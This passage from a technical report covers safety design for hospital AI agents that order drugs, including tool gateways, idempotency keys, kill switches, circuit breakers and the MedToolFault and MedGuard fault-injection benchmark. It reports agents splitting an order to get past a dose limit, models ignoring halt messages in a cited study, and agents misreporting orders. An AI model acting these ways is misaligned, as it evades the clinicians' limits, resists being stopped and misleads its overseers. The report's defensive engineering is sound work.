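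Constrained generation can also hide a misunderstanding. Suppose the doctor asks for intravenous potassium. If the model calls the potassium tool, it can only write "oral" or "feeding-tube", so it produces a valid order that the doctor didn't ask for. Without the constraint, the model might have written "intravenous", and the gateway would have refused the call and revealed the problem. One remedy is to add a value such as "other" to each list and have the gateway send those calls to a person.

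The gateway also checks every call that reaches it, whatever produced the call. Constrained generation shapes only what one model writes, usually on the supplier's computers, so it has no effect on a call from an attacker's script or from a second agent whose developers forgot to turn it on.

### FHIR profiles and the second check

Once a call passes, the tool turns it into a FHIR resource and sends it to the record system. FHIR leaves many fields optional because its definitions have to suit hospitals all over the world. A profile is a published set of extra rules for one type of resource in one setting. For example, a national profile might require every medication order to include a dose. Microsoft's *Validate FHIR resources against profiles in Azure Health Data Services* shows a patient record failing validation because the profile requires exactly one gender entry and the record has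 none.

According to HL7, a validator checks whether a resource's fields exist in the specification, how many times each one appears, whether the values and codes are valid, and whether the resource follows its profile and the rules that link fields together. HL7 leaves what it calls business rules outside the specification, including looking for duplicates, confirming that references lead to real records and checking that the user has permission. A profile could therefore stop the potassium order with the wrong unit, but it would accept the one that cites another patient's test.

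*Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026) derives a JSON schema from FHIR's definitions, uses it to constrain the model's output, and then runs HL7's validator on the result. If the validator finds errors, the software returns them to the model for another attempt.

A hospital cannot assume that its record system will validate what it receives, because servers differ in how much they check. Firely's *Validating FHIR resources*, part of the manual for one such server, treats the level of validation as a configuration setting. HL7 advises some leniency in live systems, because full validation can be slow and a strict server may discard a whole record over one odd value. HL7 generally recommends being strict about what you send and tolerant about what you receive, so the gateway has to check an agent's orders strictly before sending them.

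The record system still has to check again, because the gateway checks the tool call and not the finished resource. A bug in the tool could turn a valid 40 into a 400 after the gateway has approved it. The record may also change between the check and the write, for example if another doctor orders potassium. FHIR's `$validate` operation reports whether the server would accept a new resource or an update, without saving it. For an update, HL7 explains, this can include whether the agent is working from the current version. But not every server offers the operation, and the record may change after the server responds. Only the record system can apply the check at the moment it saves the order.

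### Who keeps the lists, and what happens to exceptions

Someone has to decide whether a parameter's maximum should be 60 or 80. Developers may not be able to judge the right number, and pharmacists, who can, may not know where to enter it. In MedAgentBench, clinicians write the request and the hospital's record administrators supply the drug codes and dosing rules, since many hospitals have their own preferred products and settings. AWS recommends keeping such limits in the gateway, apart from the tool's code, so that staff can review and change them without releasing new software.

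The lists also go out of date. If the pharmacy switches to a different brand of liquid potassium with a new code, the gateway will reject every order for it until somebody updates the schema.

Other refusals come from patients who don't fit the limits. Under the dosing rule in the running example, a potassium of 2.6 calls for 90 mEq, which is over the maximum. The gateway therefore refuses orders for the patients with the lowest potassium, who most need treatment. This may be the right decision, since a doctor should be looking at such a patient anyway, but it is only safe if a doctor finds out. During the day, she can place the order herself through the normal form in a minute or two, so a hospital can reasonably set tighter limits for an agent than for its clinicians. At night, a refused order might sit in a log until the day shift arrives, so the gateway should send it to the doctor on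 call. It should also give the agent a specific reason for the refusal, because vague error messages cause other problems.

Rules that refuse too many calls are also a problem, because staff learn to override them without checking. When Reddy and colleagues audited their gates, they found that one was right every time it refused a call and another was right in only 5% of its refusals. For a few weeks before enforcing each new rule, a hospital could log the calls the rule would have refused and have pharmacists review them.

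An agent may also get around a refusal on its own by splitting the order. After the gateway rejects 90 mEq, the agent could send separate orders for 60 and 30, and both would pass. To prevent this, the gateway has to keep a running total for each patient. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that one trained checker, PolicyGuard, still missed some violations of cumulative limits like this one. Ordinary code can add up the doses reliably, but a total doesn't show whether two identical orders for 30 mEq are two decisions or one order that the agent sent twice.

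## Making a repeated action harmless

If the reply to an order is lost and the gateway sends the order again, the record may end up with both copies. Engineers guard against this by making operations idempotent, so that repeating one has no further effect.

### Setting a value and adding a record

A function f is idempotent if applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once:

```
f(f(x)) = f(x)
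```

Here x is the state of the hospital's record and f is a tool call. If f sets an appointment's status to "cancelled", the first call changes the status and the second leaves it unchanged. If f instead creates a potassium order, a record with no potassium orders has one after the first call and two after the second.

Web commands also differ in whether they are safe to repeat. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft internet standard, lists GET, PUT and DELETE as idempotent, but not POST. FHIR servers normally create orders through POST, so HTTP itself does not prevent a repeated request from filing the same drug order twice.

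Repeating an idempotent call can still have side effects. Cancelling an appointment twice might send the patient two text messages, and a FHIR server may store each repeat of an identical PUT as a new version. *HTTP, Idempotency, and FHIR* (Davis, Grieve and Schneider, 2017) discusses these extra versions mainly as a waste of storage space.

### What a timeout leaves unknown

Suppose the gateway sends the potassium order, waits ten seconds and receives no reply. The order may never have reached the record system, or the system may have saved it but the confirmation was lost. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, adds a third possibility, that the request is still in transit and will take effect later. The gateway times out in all three cases. This is an ambiguous write, meaning the sender cannot tell whether it took effect.

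A hypothetical example shows the harm guessing can cause. Out of 1,000 orders, 2% time out, leaving 20 in doubt. Assume the record system saved half of these, none are still in transit and every retry succeeds.

| Policy after a timeout | The 10 saved orders | The 10 lost orders | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always retry | Filed twice | Filed once | 10 duplicates |
| Never retry | Filed once | Never filed | 10 missing orders |

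Mixing the two policies at random doesn't help. If the gateway retries a random fraction r of the 20, the expected result is 10r duplicates and 10(1 − r) missing orders, which always add up to 10. To do better, the gateway has to check whether each order went through or make the retry harmless.

### One key for each intended action

An idempotency key is a unique label for one intended action. It works like this:

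1. The gateway generates a random key for the order and stores it before sending anything.
2. It sends the order with the key. The record system has not seen this key before, so it saves the order and stores the key with its response.
3. The confirmation gets lost, and the gateway sends the same order with the same key.
4. The record system recognises the key and returns the stored response without creating another order.

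If the first request never arrived, the record system creates the order when the second one arrives. If the first is just late, whichever copy arrives second has no effect. All 20 doubtful orders in the example end up in the record exactly once. Li proves that this holds in general, provided the server acts on each key at most once and the sender keeps retrying until it gets a confirmation.

Jena and Dalal also say that the server should return a conflict error if a retry arrives while it is still processing the first request. It should refuse a request that reuses an old key with new content, such as a dose of 60 instead of 40. Servers may delete keys after a time, and a retry after that would create a second order, so the gateway has to stop retrying before then.

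If a hospital's record system doesn't accept keys, the hospital can store them in the gateway, though this gives less protection. The gateway can then ignore a repeated call from the agent. But if the gateway's own request to the record system times out, it has no record of whether the order exists.

The model should not control the key. In Li's simulated business services, agents retried delayed requests 432 times with the original key and produced no duplicates. In two other cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. A server cannot connect two different keys, so the cause is clear even from two cases. Scripted agents in an earlier test, IdempotencyBench, had the same problem. Another 56 retries followed a first attempt with no key, and 68% of those produced duplicates. Li recommends that software outside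 the model assign one key to each intended action and replace any key the model supplies on a retry.

### Conditional create

FHIR has a similar mechanism of its own, called conditional create. The request to file a new order carries a search, and the server creates the order only if the search finds nothing:

```
POST  MedicationRequest
If-None-Exist: identifier=https://hospital.example/agent-actions|a7f3
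```

The gateway also writes the key, a7f3, into the order's identifier field, so that the search will find any copy an earlier attempt saved. HL7 defines the possible outcomes:

| The search finds | What the server does | Status code |
|---|---|---|
| No match | Creates the order | 201 |
| One match | Ignores the new order and reports success | 200 |
| Several matches | Refuses, because the search was too broad | 412 |

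The search criteria determine what counts as a duplicate. If they matched any active potassium order for the patient, the search would also block a second order that she needed, and the agent might mistake the 200 response for confirmation that a new order had been created.

The mechanism also depends on the server's search working properly. A 2022 bug report on GitHub describes a server that ignored the identifier in a conditional create, matched 292 patient records and refused the request. If the server had held only one record, the same fault would have produced a 200, wrongly indicating that the new record already existed. After a 200, the gateway should therefore read the existing order and confirm that it has the right key.

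If a doctor deletes an order while a retry is on its way, the retry will create the order again, because deleted orders, according to HL7, no longer appear in searches. If she marks the order as cancelled instead, it stays in the record, where the search can find it.

Some servers let the gateway choose a new order's record number and file the order with PUT. Repeating the request then overwrites that order instead of adding another. However, overwriting can undo any changes a doctor made in the meantime.

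### Version checks on updates

Idempotence guarantees that a repeated action is harmless only if nothing else changes the record in between. Suppose the agent changes a draft potassium order to "active" and the confirmation gets lost. A doctor sees the order and cancels it, and then the gateway retries, which makes the order active again. If f is the activation and g is the doctor's cancellation, f(g(f(x))) is not the same as g(f(x)), even though f is idempotent.

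A version check stops a retried update from overwriting a doctor's later cancellation. The server numbers each version of a record, and the gateway sends its update with an `If-Match` header containing the number it last read, say 23. The first attempt produces version 24 and the doctor's cancellation produces 25, so the server refuses the retry, which still contains 23, with a 412 error. The check also works when two agents edit the same order at once, because the server accepts only the first update to arrive.

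A contributor to openEHR, another standard for health records, complained that repeating a successful version-checked update fails with the same 412 error as a conflict with somebody else's change. After a refusal, the gateway therefore has to read the record again to see whether its own first attempt or somebody else changed the version. Servers also return different codes for this conflict. HAPI FHIR's *REST Operations*, the documentation for an open-source server, gives 409.

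### Reading the record before repeating

If the record system supports none of this, the gateway can search for the order after a timeout and resend it only if the search finds nothing. In the example of 1,000 orders, this removes all the errors, because every order that timed out had been either saved or lost by the time the gateway searched.

Checking for an order before resending it fails when the order is still in transit. Li proves that checking alone cannot fix this. Suppose the gateway finds nothing because the order was lost. To get the patient her potassium, it must resend the order at some point, perhaps after five minutes. If the original is only slow and will arrive after six minutes, the gateway observes exactly the same things in the first five, so it resends then too and the patient gets two orders. The proof no longer applies if the gateway knows the longest possible delay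 and can wait it out, but Li notes that few services document one.

Search results can also lag behind the record. If new orders take two minutes to appear, the gateway has to allow for that delay as well as for the slow request. A hospital may reasonably decide that, after a certain wait, the gateway should mark the order "unknown" and ask a pharmacist to check it.

### What FHIR requires and what vendors support

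All of these remedies need support from the record system, but the standards require little of it. FHIR's web interface doesn't define an idempotency key. Jena and Dalal's proposal is still a draft, which was due to expire in April 2026. Most of the organisations they list as using such keys are payment companies, and none is an EHR vendor.

Conditional create is an optional part of FHIR, and HL7 still labels it "trial use" in the fifth release. HL7 recommends full version tracking but does not require it, because many working systems lack it and "cannot easily be re-engineered". Each server publishes a capability statement that declares which of three levels of version support it offers.

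Support among the major vendors is uncertain. Oracle documents conditional create for its Healthcare Data Repository, but that is a different product from Millennium, its hospital record system. Hospitals that run Millennium, Epic or Meditech should check whether their own system supports it for medication orders, since a server may support it for only some types of record. The simplest test is to send the same conditional create twice to a test copy of the system and count the orders. A server that doesn't recognise the `If-None-Exist` line might ignore it and create both.

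Some systems have no suitable interface. Ngo, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* that, in their experience, few laboratory systems offer comprehensive interfaces to outside software, and even those that do may not let it place orders.

### Telling a repeat from a new decision

When the gateway itself retries a request, it can identify both requests as the same action. A repeat is harder to identify when the model receives a timeout error and writes a new tool call, because the new call may look different. The gateway then has to determine whether to reuse the old key.

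One approach is to compute the key from the call's contents. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) combine the agent's identity, the type of action, the parameters and a block of time into a short code that serves as the key. An exact repeat within the same block gets the same key. But if the model writes "KCl" the second time instead of "potassium chloride", the key changes and no longer protects against the repeat. A second agent placing the same order also gets a different key.

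The system in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key only from fields that the developer selects, so rewording the other fields doesn't change it. By default, the tool returns the first call's result for any call with the same key in the next 24 hours. Suppose a patient needs 40 mEq in the morning and, after another blood test, 40 more in the afternoon. If the selected fields are patient, drug and dose, the tool returns the morning's confirmation for the afternoon order, the agent reports that it has placed the order, and the patient misses a dose.

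A hospital could avoid both problems by basing the key on the clinical decision. Each order in the running example cites the potassium test behind it, so the gateway could compute the key from the patient, the tool and the test's record number. The afternoon's test has a new record number, so the second order gets a new key and goes through. A reworded order still cites the morning's test, so it gets the same key as the original.

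The same key would prevent a duplicate order when two agents respond to one result at the same time, as long as the database refuses to store a key twice. Without that rule, the server could check for the key for both requests before storing it for either, and create two orders. If the agents chose different doses, the server would receive one key with two different contents and reject the second request, and the gateway could pass the disagreement to a doctor.

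This rule is too strict when a doctor wants to order two doses based on one test. She would have to place the second order herself, or the tool would need a field for the dose's number in the series. Messages to patients might not cite a test or anything similar, so their keys would have to come from the doctor's request or the step in the agent's task.

### When a duplicate has already happened

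Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as cancelling a duplicate order. It works well if somebody notices the duplicate before the pharmacy dispenses the drug. Li still counts a duplicate even if the agent later reversed it, because a customer who gets a refund for a double charge was still charged twice.

Cancelling the order after a nurse has given the second dose corrects the record but doesn't help the patient, who needs a blood test and perhaps a heart monitor and treatment. Each of these is a clinical decision with its own risks. Similarly, once a patient has read a message, the hospital can only send a correction. For actions like these, preventing the duplicate matters much more than being able to reverse it.

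Compensation also matters when a task fails halfway, such as after the agent has booked an infusion but before it has ordered the drug. FHIR offers transactions, in which the server makes either all of the changes in a group or none, though this too is optional. A transaction covers only one server and cannot undo a text message that has already been sent. Each compensating action is also a write that may time out, so it needs its own key.

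### Tools labelled "idempotent"

The Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers use the label `idempotentHint` to mark a tool as safe to call again with the same arguments. The label is false by default, which is the cautious choice. If it is true, an agent's software could retry the call automatically after a timeout.

The label is the developer's claim. A developer might attach it to an order tool that sends a plain POST, and the protocol would not stop the second order. The Model Context Protocol maintainers state that labels may be wrong and that software must not trust them unless it trusts the server that supplies them. Even an accurate label covers only calls with the same arguments, so it does not cover a repeat request that the model has reworded.

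Li argues that the protocol should include a standard idempotency-key field that the server would have to honour. Until the protocol has one, a hospital can test each tool that writes to the record by discarding the first confirmation, repeating the call and counting the orders in the record.

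## What a kill switch stops and what it leaves behind

Suppose a laboratory analyser develops a fault and reports every potassium level 0.4 too low. A patient whose true level is 3.5 appears to have 3.1, and the agent orders 40 mEq of potassium she doesn't need. The order cites a real, recent test and follows the dosing rule, so it passes every check at the gateway, as do similar orders for other patients. The fault shows up only as a pattern across many orders. Once somebody notices the pattern, the hospital needs a way to stop the agent.

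### Five levels of stopping

A kill switch can be as narrow as cancelling one order or as broad as halting every agent in the hospital. Each hospital has to decide who may use which switch. The table shows one reasonable arrangement, in which the people closest to the patient control the stops that are easiest to reverse.

| Level | Where the switch sits | Who might use it | When it takes effect |
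|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel one call | Gateway | The doctor using the agent | At once, if the gateway has not yet sent the call |
| Disable one tool | The gateway's list of permitted tools | A pharmacist, the nurse in charge or an automatic rule | At the tool's next call |
| Make the agent read-only | A gateway rule that refuses all writes | Any clinician on the ward | At the next write |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | The server that issues them | Security staff | Within seconds, or after several minutes |
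| Halt every agent | The gateway and the machines that run the agents | The manager on call | Within seconds |

For the analyser fault, disabling the order writer would be enough. The agent could still read charts and send messages. If an attacker may have taken over the agent, even reading is dangerous, so the hospital should also revoke the agent's credentials.

Cancelling a single call may not stop it. Agent frameworks usually include functions for cancelling a run or pausing it for approval. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six of these frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, using small scripted workflows without a language model. In all six, an action could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In five, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread, a part of the program that keeps running unless it checks for a cancellation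 signal.

Pausing for approval had a similar gap. Five of the frameworks can pause before an action, and in all five, another action from the same step went ahead during the pause. If an agent proposes a potassium order and a text message telling the patient about it in the same step, the message might go out while the doctor is still deciding whether to approve the order. Khan found that models doing more natural customer-service tasks made their writes one at a time, so this gap could go unnoticed for a long time in ordinary use.

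Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework. The gate holds each write until the decision arrives and rejects writes from a cancelled run. In the tests, it blocked every violation and took about a millisecond per write. Like a hospital's tool gateway, it works only if no write can bypass it.

None of these switches should rely on the model to stop itself. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), two OpenAI models kept working in all 40 trials in which the system they were using sent them a halt message mid-task.

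### Why a revoked token may still work

Before an agent's software can use the health record, it gets an access token from the hospital's authorisation server. The token is a string of characters that works like a temporary pass, and the software sends it with every request. Staff can revoke the token, but the record system may keep accepting it for a while.

The reason lies in how the record system checks the token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the internet standard for cancelling tokens, describes two common designs. In one, the token is only a reference, and the record system checks it with the authorisation server at every request. Revocation then takes effect at the next request, apart from any delay while the change spreads between servers. In the other, the token is self-contained and carries its own permissions and expiry time, so the record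 system can check it without contacting another server. This saves a request each time, but the record system can't detect a revocation unless the hospital builds a separate channel for it.

Short token lifetimes limit how long an agent can keep working after its access is revoked. For software that runs without a user authorising it at the time, HL7 recommends that access tokens last no more than 300 seconds. An agent making six writes a minute could make 30 writes with a token issued just before the revocation. HL7 doesn't specify how a record system should validate tokens, so a hospital has to ask its vendor which design it uses. Oracle's *Authorization Framework* presents tokens as a way to force frequent checks that access hasn't been revoked. With self-contained tokens, those checks happen only when a token expires and the software asks for another.

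Revoking a token also doesn't stop the software from requesting a new one. Unattended software identifies itself to the authorisation server with its own key, and HL7 expects it to request new tokens as needed. Staff therefore have to disable the software's registration as well.

The gateway must be able to refuse calls itself. Before it forwards a call, it can read a stop flag, a stored value that staff set when they press the switch. If the flag is on, or the gateway cannot read it, the gateway blocks the call, even if the agent's token is still valid. Staff still need to revoke the token in case an attacker has copied it and can contact the record system directly. It makes sense to set the flag first, because it works fastest, and then revoke the credentials.

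### How many actions get through

Even a perfect switch does nothing until somebody uses it. The number of actions an agent takes between the start of a fault and the stop is roughly:

```
actions after a fault  =  rate × (detection + decision + propagation time)
```

Detection is the time until a person or a program notices the fault. Decision is the time it takes to choose a response and find someone with the authority to carry it out, and propagation is the time until every copy of the gateway has received the stop. Suppose the agent makes 6 writes a minute, a pharmacist notices the odd run of potassium orders after 10 minutes, the decision takes 2 minutes and the stop takes half a minute to spread:

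```
6 × (10 + 2 + 0.5)  =  75 writes
```

The next table changes one part of the system at a time.

| Change | Calculation | Writes after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × 12.5 | 75 |
| The stop spreads instantly | 6 × 12 | 72 |
| Staff notice in 5 minutes | 6 × 7.5 | 45 |
| The gateway allows only 2 writes a minute | 2 × 12.5 | 25 |
| A circuit breaker stops the tool after 2 minutes | 6 × 2 | 12 |

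Making the switch faster prevents only three writes, because most of the 12.5 minutes pass before anyone presses it. A hospital would usually do more good by spending the money on noticing faults sooner.

A rate cap reduces the damage without anyone having to notice the fault, but it also slows work when nothing is wrong. An agent with 60 routine writes would take half an hour instead of ten minutes, which hardly matters for overnight paperwork but could matter for urgent orders. The calculation holds only if staff notice the fault just as quickly under the cap. If the pharmacist became suspicious only after seeing a certain number of odd orders, she would take longer to reach that number, and the cap would help less.

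A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops a tool when a measured quantity passes a limit. The one in the table might allow 12 potassium orders an hour across the hospital. At 6 orders a minute, the agent reaches the limit in two minutes, and the gateway refuses the thirteenth order. Under a cap of 2 a minute, the breaker would take six minutes to trip but would still allow 12 orders. Counting orders therefore limits the number of mistakes however fast the agent works. The count has to include all agents, because 20 agents with separate limits of 12 could file 240 orders between them.

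Breakers catch only faults that affect what they measure. If the agent swapped doses between pairs of patients, the number of orders would stay normal and this breaker would not trip. Other useful measures include the share of calls that the gateway refuses and the share of the agent's orders that pharmacists cancel. A breaker can also trip when nothing is wrong, for instance when the laboratory releases all the morning's results at once. Like the gateway's other rules, a breaker should therefore have a trial run in the logs that includes some busy days.

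### What remains after a stop

If the hospital halts the agent after those 75 writes, the switch prevents further writes but does not undo the earlier ones. Active orders remain in the pharmacy's queue, and nurses will give the drug unless somebody intervenes. A daily order can keep producing new doses for days after the agent has stopped.

Messages may also be waiting in a queue beyond the gateway. If the messenger tool has handed a text to the hospital's messaging service for delivery at 9 a.m., the service will send it even if the agent has been stopped by then. A complete shutdown therefore needs a way to hold queued messages as well as block new calls.

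Half-finished work can be the most dangerous thing a kill switch leaves behind. Doctors often order related items as a set, such as intravenous potassium, heart monitoring and a repeat blood test four hours later. If the agent stops after ordering the potassium, the patient receives the drug without the precautions that make it reasonably safe. FHIR transactions can prevent this when all the orders go to one server in one request. They don't help if the agent planned to order the repeat test only after the infusion, and *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* notes that agents start sequences of actions lasting hours or days.

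*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) gives an example with warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular tests. The patient is travelling when her test is due, so an agent reschedules it, tells her that her last result was fine and closes the task. Each step is defensible, but closing the task may delete the only reminder of the new test. If the hospital then switches the agent off, nobody is waiting for the result.

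They propose keeping a ledger of these obligations outside the agent. Each entry records what has to happen, by when, and who is responsible, and stays open until someone verifies completion or cancels it with a clinical reason. The ledger would remain intact if the agent were stopped, because the agent doesn't hold it or have the authority to close its entries. They have not tested this conceptual framework on patients.

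### Reaching a safe state

In a safe state, the agent can do no further harm and patients' care can continue. Cutting the power alone does not ensure that care can continue. The gateway should refuse new writes and hold outgoing messages, while monitoring continues and the hospital keeps a list of unfinished work. Liu and Liu describe four settings for an agent's authority: full delegated action, restricted action, recommendations only and human control. Monitoring and the ability to call for help should keep working in all four.

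Next, staff reconcile the gateway's log with the hospital's records. They can sort the agent's writes into those that took effect, those that did not and those still in doubt. The gateway can help by searching the records for each write's idempotency key. The gateway should not resend a doubtful order during a stop, even with its original key, because the order itself may be wrong.

A clinician then has to decide what to do about each order that took effect. At two minutes each, 75 orders would take a pharmacist two and a half hours, so she should start with the doses that nurses are due to give next. She may have to call the ward about doses already given. This work is another reason to limit the number of writes an agent can make.

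Someone also has to take over the unfinished work. Liu and Liu argue that the receiving clinician should understand what the agent has done and explicitly accept responsibility for what remains, and that the system should contact a backup if nobody accepts in time. They argue that acknowledging an alert is not enough. At 3 a.m., a doctor might dismiss an alert on her phone and go back to the patient in front of her.

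### Rule-based fallback in surgical monitoring

A simpler program can take over some of an agent's work. Pylarinou, Gortzis and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring*, designed a system of six agents that follow heart and lung patients from before surgery until after discharge. Each agent has a fallback that uses fixed rules and no language model. The fallback takes over if the model needs more than two seconds to respond, produces an error or tries to use a tool not on its list. The last condition also makes the fallback a kind of circuit breaker, because an agent loses control of the task if it attempts a forbidden action.

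During surgery, some measurements trigger the rules directly, including a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 30 seconds, a heart rate below 40 or above 160 for more than 20 seconds, and an oxygen saturation below 88% for more than a minute. In one scenario, the patient's pressure drops to 52 mmHg as the team takes her off the heart-lung machine. The fallback alerts the theatre within a tenth of a second of the trigger, and the agent adds an assessment of possible causes about a second later.

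Pylarinou and colleagues have not implemented the design, so the times are estimates. Saving a second also matters little when the rule waits 30 seconds before it triggers. The stronger argument for the fallback is that it would still work if the model were slow, wrong or unavailable. Like the gateway's rules, though, it covers only problems that somebody anticipated, which is why Pylarinou and colleagues used language models. The fallback can raise an alarm about low blood pressure, but it cannot take over a complicated discharge plan, which has to go to a person.

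### When stopping harms patients

A hospital that relies on an agent may harm patients by switching it off. If only the agent chases overdue blood tests, the tests will stay overdue. Liu and Liu similarly note that in places with few clinicians, narrowing what an agent may do can leave patients with no timely care.

Figures on hospital computer failures give only a rough idea of what is at stake when a kill switch is used. Becker's Hospital Review's *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records* repeats a claim from the hospital group's press release that long outages of the health record have been linked to a 20% rise in 30-day mortality for some patients. This figure is a poor guide to the danger of a kill switch because the release was promoting a product for such outages, and because losing the entire record is much worse than losing an agent while the record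 still works.

The best reply to the objection is to stop writes first. A read-only agent can still find low potassium results and show them to a doctor, who places the orders herself. This removes most of the danger from a faulty agent and keeps much of its benefit, though it gives staff more work. It also makes people more willing to use the switch, because a false alarm leads to an hour of extra typing instead of an outage. The main exception is a half-finished set of orders, where a missing write is itself dangerous, so the gateway should send those cases to a clinician immediately.

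A hospital can also prepare for a shutdown and rehearse it. Parkview keeps a separate, read-only copy of its patient records that staff can open on their phones when the main system or network is down. A hospital could likewise keep a current list of its agents' open tasks that staff can read without the agents. Liu and Liu suggest interrupting agents at random and at risky moments to measure how long clinicians take to take over and what they miss. A ward that cannot manage for an hour without its agent in a planned exercise is unlikely to manage during a real fault, and the hospital should reduce the ward's dependence on the agent before giving the agent more to do.

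The objection gets stronger over time. In the first month, everyone on the ward remembers how to do the agent's job. After three years, some of those people will have left, and the hospital may have cut their posts. Regular rehearsals keep staff practised in the old procedure, but they take up time that the agent was supposed to save.

### Restarting

Some stops can safely end automatically. If the gateway pauses a read tool because the laboratory system is slow, it can try again a minute later. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) classifies halts by how long the agent's behaviour stays beyond a threshold of drift from its approved baseline. If the drift falls back below the threshold within a set period, the halt is transient and the software may recover automatically. If the drift stays above the threshold for the whole period, the halt is persistent and the decision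 must be made outside the running system. In either case the system may not change its own baseline, since it could otherwise end any halt by redefining normal behaviour.

For tools that write to patients' records, duration alone is a weak test. In the analyser example, the number of orders might return to normal because the agent had worked through the whole ward. Liu and Liu would require a person to restore the agent's authority for a stated purpose and period. They would also require more than an improved reading as evidence that the conditions for safe use have returned.

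Restarting can also repeat old work. Khan found that LangGraph, in both its Python and JavaScript versions, reruns an interrupted step from the beginning, so an action before the pause happens twice. Three of the other frameworks avoid this by keeping a record of completed work. The gateway should keep its idempotency keys through the stop to prevent such repeats. It should also discard queued orders, because the test results behind them may be out of date. The agent can then return in stages, starting with reads, then drafts for a doctor to approve, and finally orders under a low rate cap.

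### The stop procedure in EU law

The EU AI Act requires that people overseeing an AI system it classifies as high-risk be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state" (Article 14(4)(e), quoted in the European Commission's *Article 14*). The clause sets no time limit and does not define a safe state, so developers and hospitals have to work out both for each use. A button that cut off an agent halfway through a set of orders would probably not meet the requirement.

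The requirement does not apply yet. High-risk obligations were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed on 29 July that the amendments were in force. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as access to essential services. For AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, including medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

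Which date applies to a hospital agent depends on what it does. An agent that recommends or orders treatment may count as a medical device and get the later date, while one that only books rooms may not be high-risk. Developers can easily misclassify their systems. Pylarinou and colleagues place their surgical system under Annex III because it assists clinical decisions, but the areas White & Case list for that annex do not include clinical decision support.

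## Experiments with tools that fail

An agent that does well when every tool works may do badly on a hospital network where some tools fail. Fault injection tests this by making a tool fail on purpose. Experimenters put a program between the agent and the record system that interferes with a response, for example by dropping the confirmation of an order. They then check both the agent's answer and the final record, because an agent can report that it has ordered potassium when the record contains either no order or two orders.

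### The six faults in MedToolFault

Zhan and colleagues did this for hospital agents. Their benchmark, MedToolFault, uses the simulated record system from MedAgentBench but carries out the agents' orders. It has 806 test cases with faults, in six classes:

| Fault | What the agent encounters | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Interface drift | The server rejects the usual name for a search field, though its documentation gives the correct one | 152 |
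| Temporary failure | The server returns an error that a retry would clear | 255 |
| Stale evidence | An old result appears in place of the latest | 71 |
| Wrong patient | The results belong to other patients | 104 |
| Conflicting sources | A preliminary result differs from the final one in the main record | 104 |
| Ambiguous write | An order times out after the server saved it (60 cases) or without being saved (60 cases) | 120 |

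The timeout message is the same in both kinds of ambiguous write.

A run counts as a "safe success" if the answer is correct, the record contains every required change and nothing forbidden has happened to it. The totals include runs in which the agent never reached the broken tool, because excluding them would limit the results to agents that got far enough to encounter the fault.

Zhan and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. They ran one of them, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode on and off, for a total of nine configurations. The study contains 127,861 evaluations, including follow-up experiments. Each configuration failed between 32.2% and 67.8% of the runs with a fault on tasks it had solved when the tools worked. Because the agents could already do these tasks, the failures mostly reflect how they handled the faults.

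### How MedGuard checks reads and writes

The same team built MedGuard, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, much like a hospital's tool gateway. MedGuard cannot see the benchmark's answers. When the agent looks up a laboratory result, MedGuard itself fetches the result from the main record and follows any links to further pages. It keeps only final or corrected results for the right patient and the right test. It also retries failed reads a limited number of times.

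For a write, such as a potassium order, MedGuard works like this:

1. It searches for equivalent orders already in the patient's record and notes their record numbers.
2. It sends the new order.
3. If the response leaves the outcome unclear, it searches again.
4. If it finds exactly one new equivalent order, it treats that as the agent's order and does not resend. If it finds none, it sends the order once more. If it finds several, or the search fails, it leaves the outcome unconfirmed.

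The comparison works only if a saved order shows up in searches at once and nobody else places an equivalent order in the meantime.

MedGuard raised the rate of safe success in all nine configurations, by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points on the tasks each could solve with working tools. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on gained the most. Across all tasks, it succeeded in 87.8% of runs with working tools, 44.8% with faults, and 88.6% with faults and MedGuard. Qwen2.5-14B gained the least, and its improvement across all tasks was too small to distinguish from zero.

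In a follow-up with four models, Zhan and colleagues compared MedGuard with simply giving the agents a checklist for verifying the patient, the evidence and the outcome of each write. MedGuard had a clear advantage over the checklist for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. The checklist made no real difference to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, which succeeded in 70.0% of faulted runs without it and 69.4% with it, compared with 92.2% with MedGuard. For Ministral-3-8B, the checklist added 11 points and MedGuard added 30.

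The duplicate test used the 60 cases in which the server had saved the order before the timeout. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on created 51 duplicates under an ordinary retry policy and 5 on its own. No configuration created a duplicate with MedGuard. This means little for Llama and Phi-4-mini, which created none without it either and did poorly on the tasks overall, because an agent that rarely places an order has few chances to duplicate one.

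### Where MedGuard made things worse

Zhan and colleagues also counted unsafe states, in which the record contains a forbidden change such as a duplicate order or an order with the wrong patient or content. The table shows five of the models. Its success rates cover all 806 faulted cases, and its unsafe states come from the 202 that required a change to the record.

| Model | Safe success, unguarded | Safe success, MedGuard | Unsafe states, unguarded | Unsafe states, MedGuard |
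|---|---|---|---|---|
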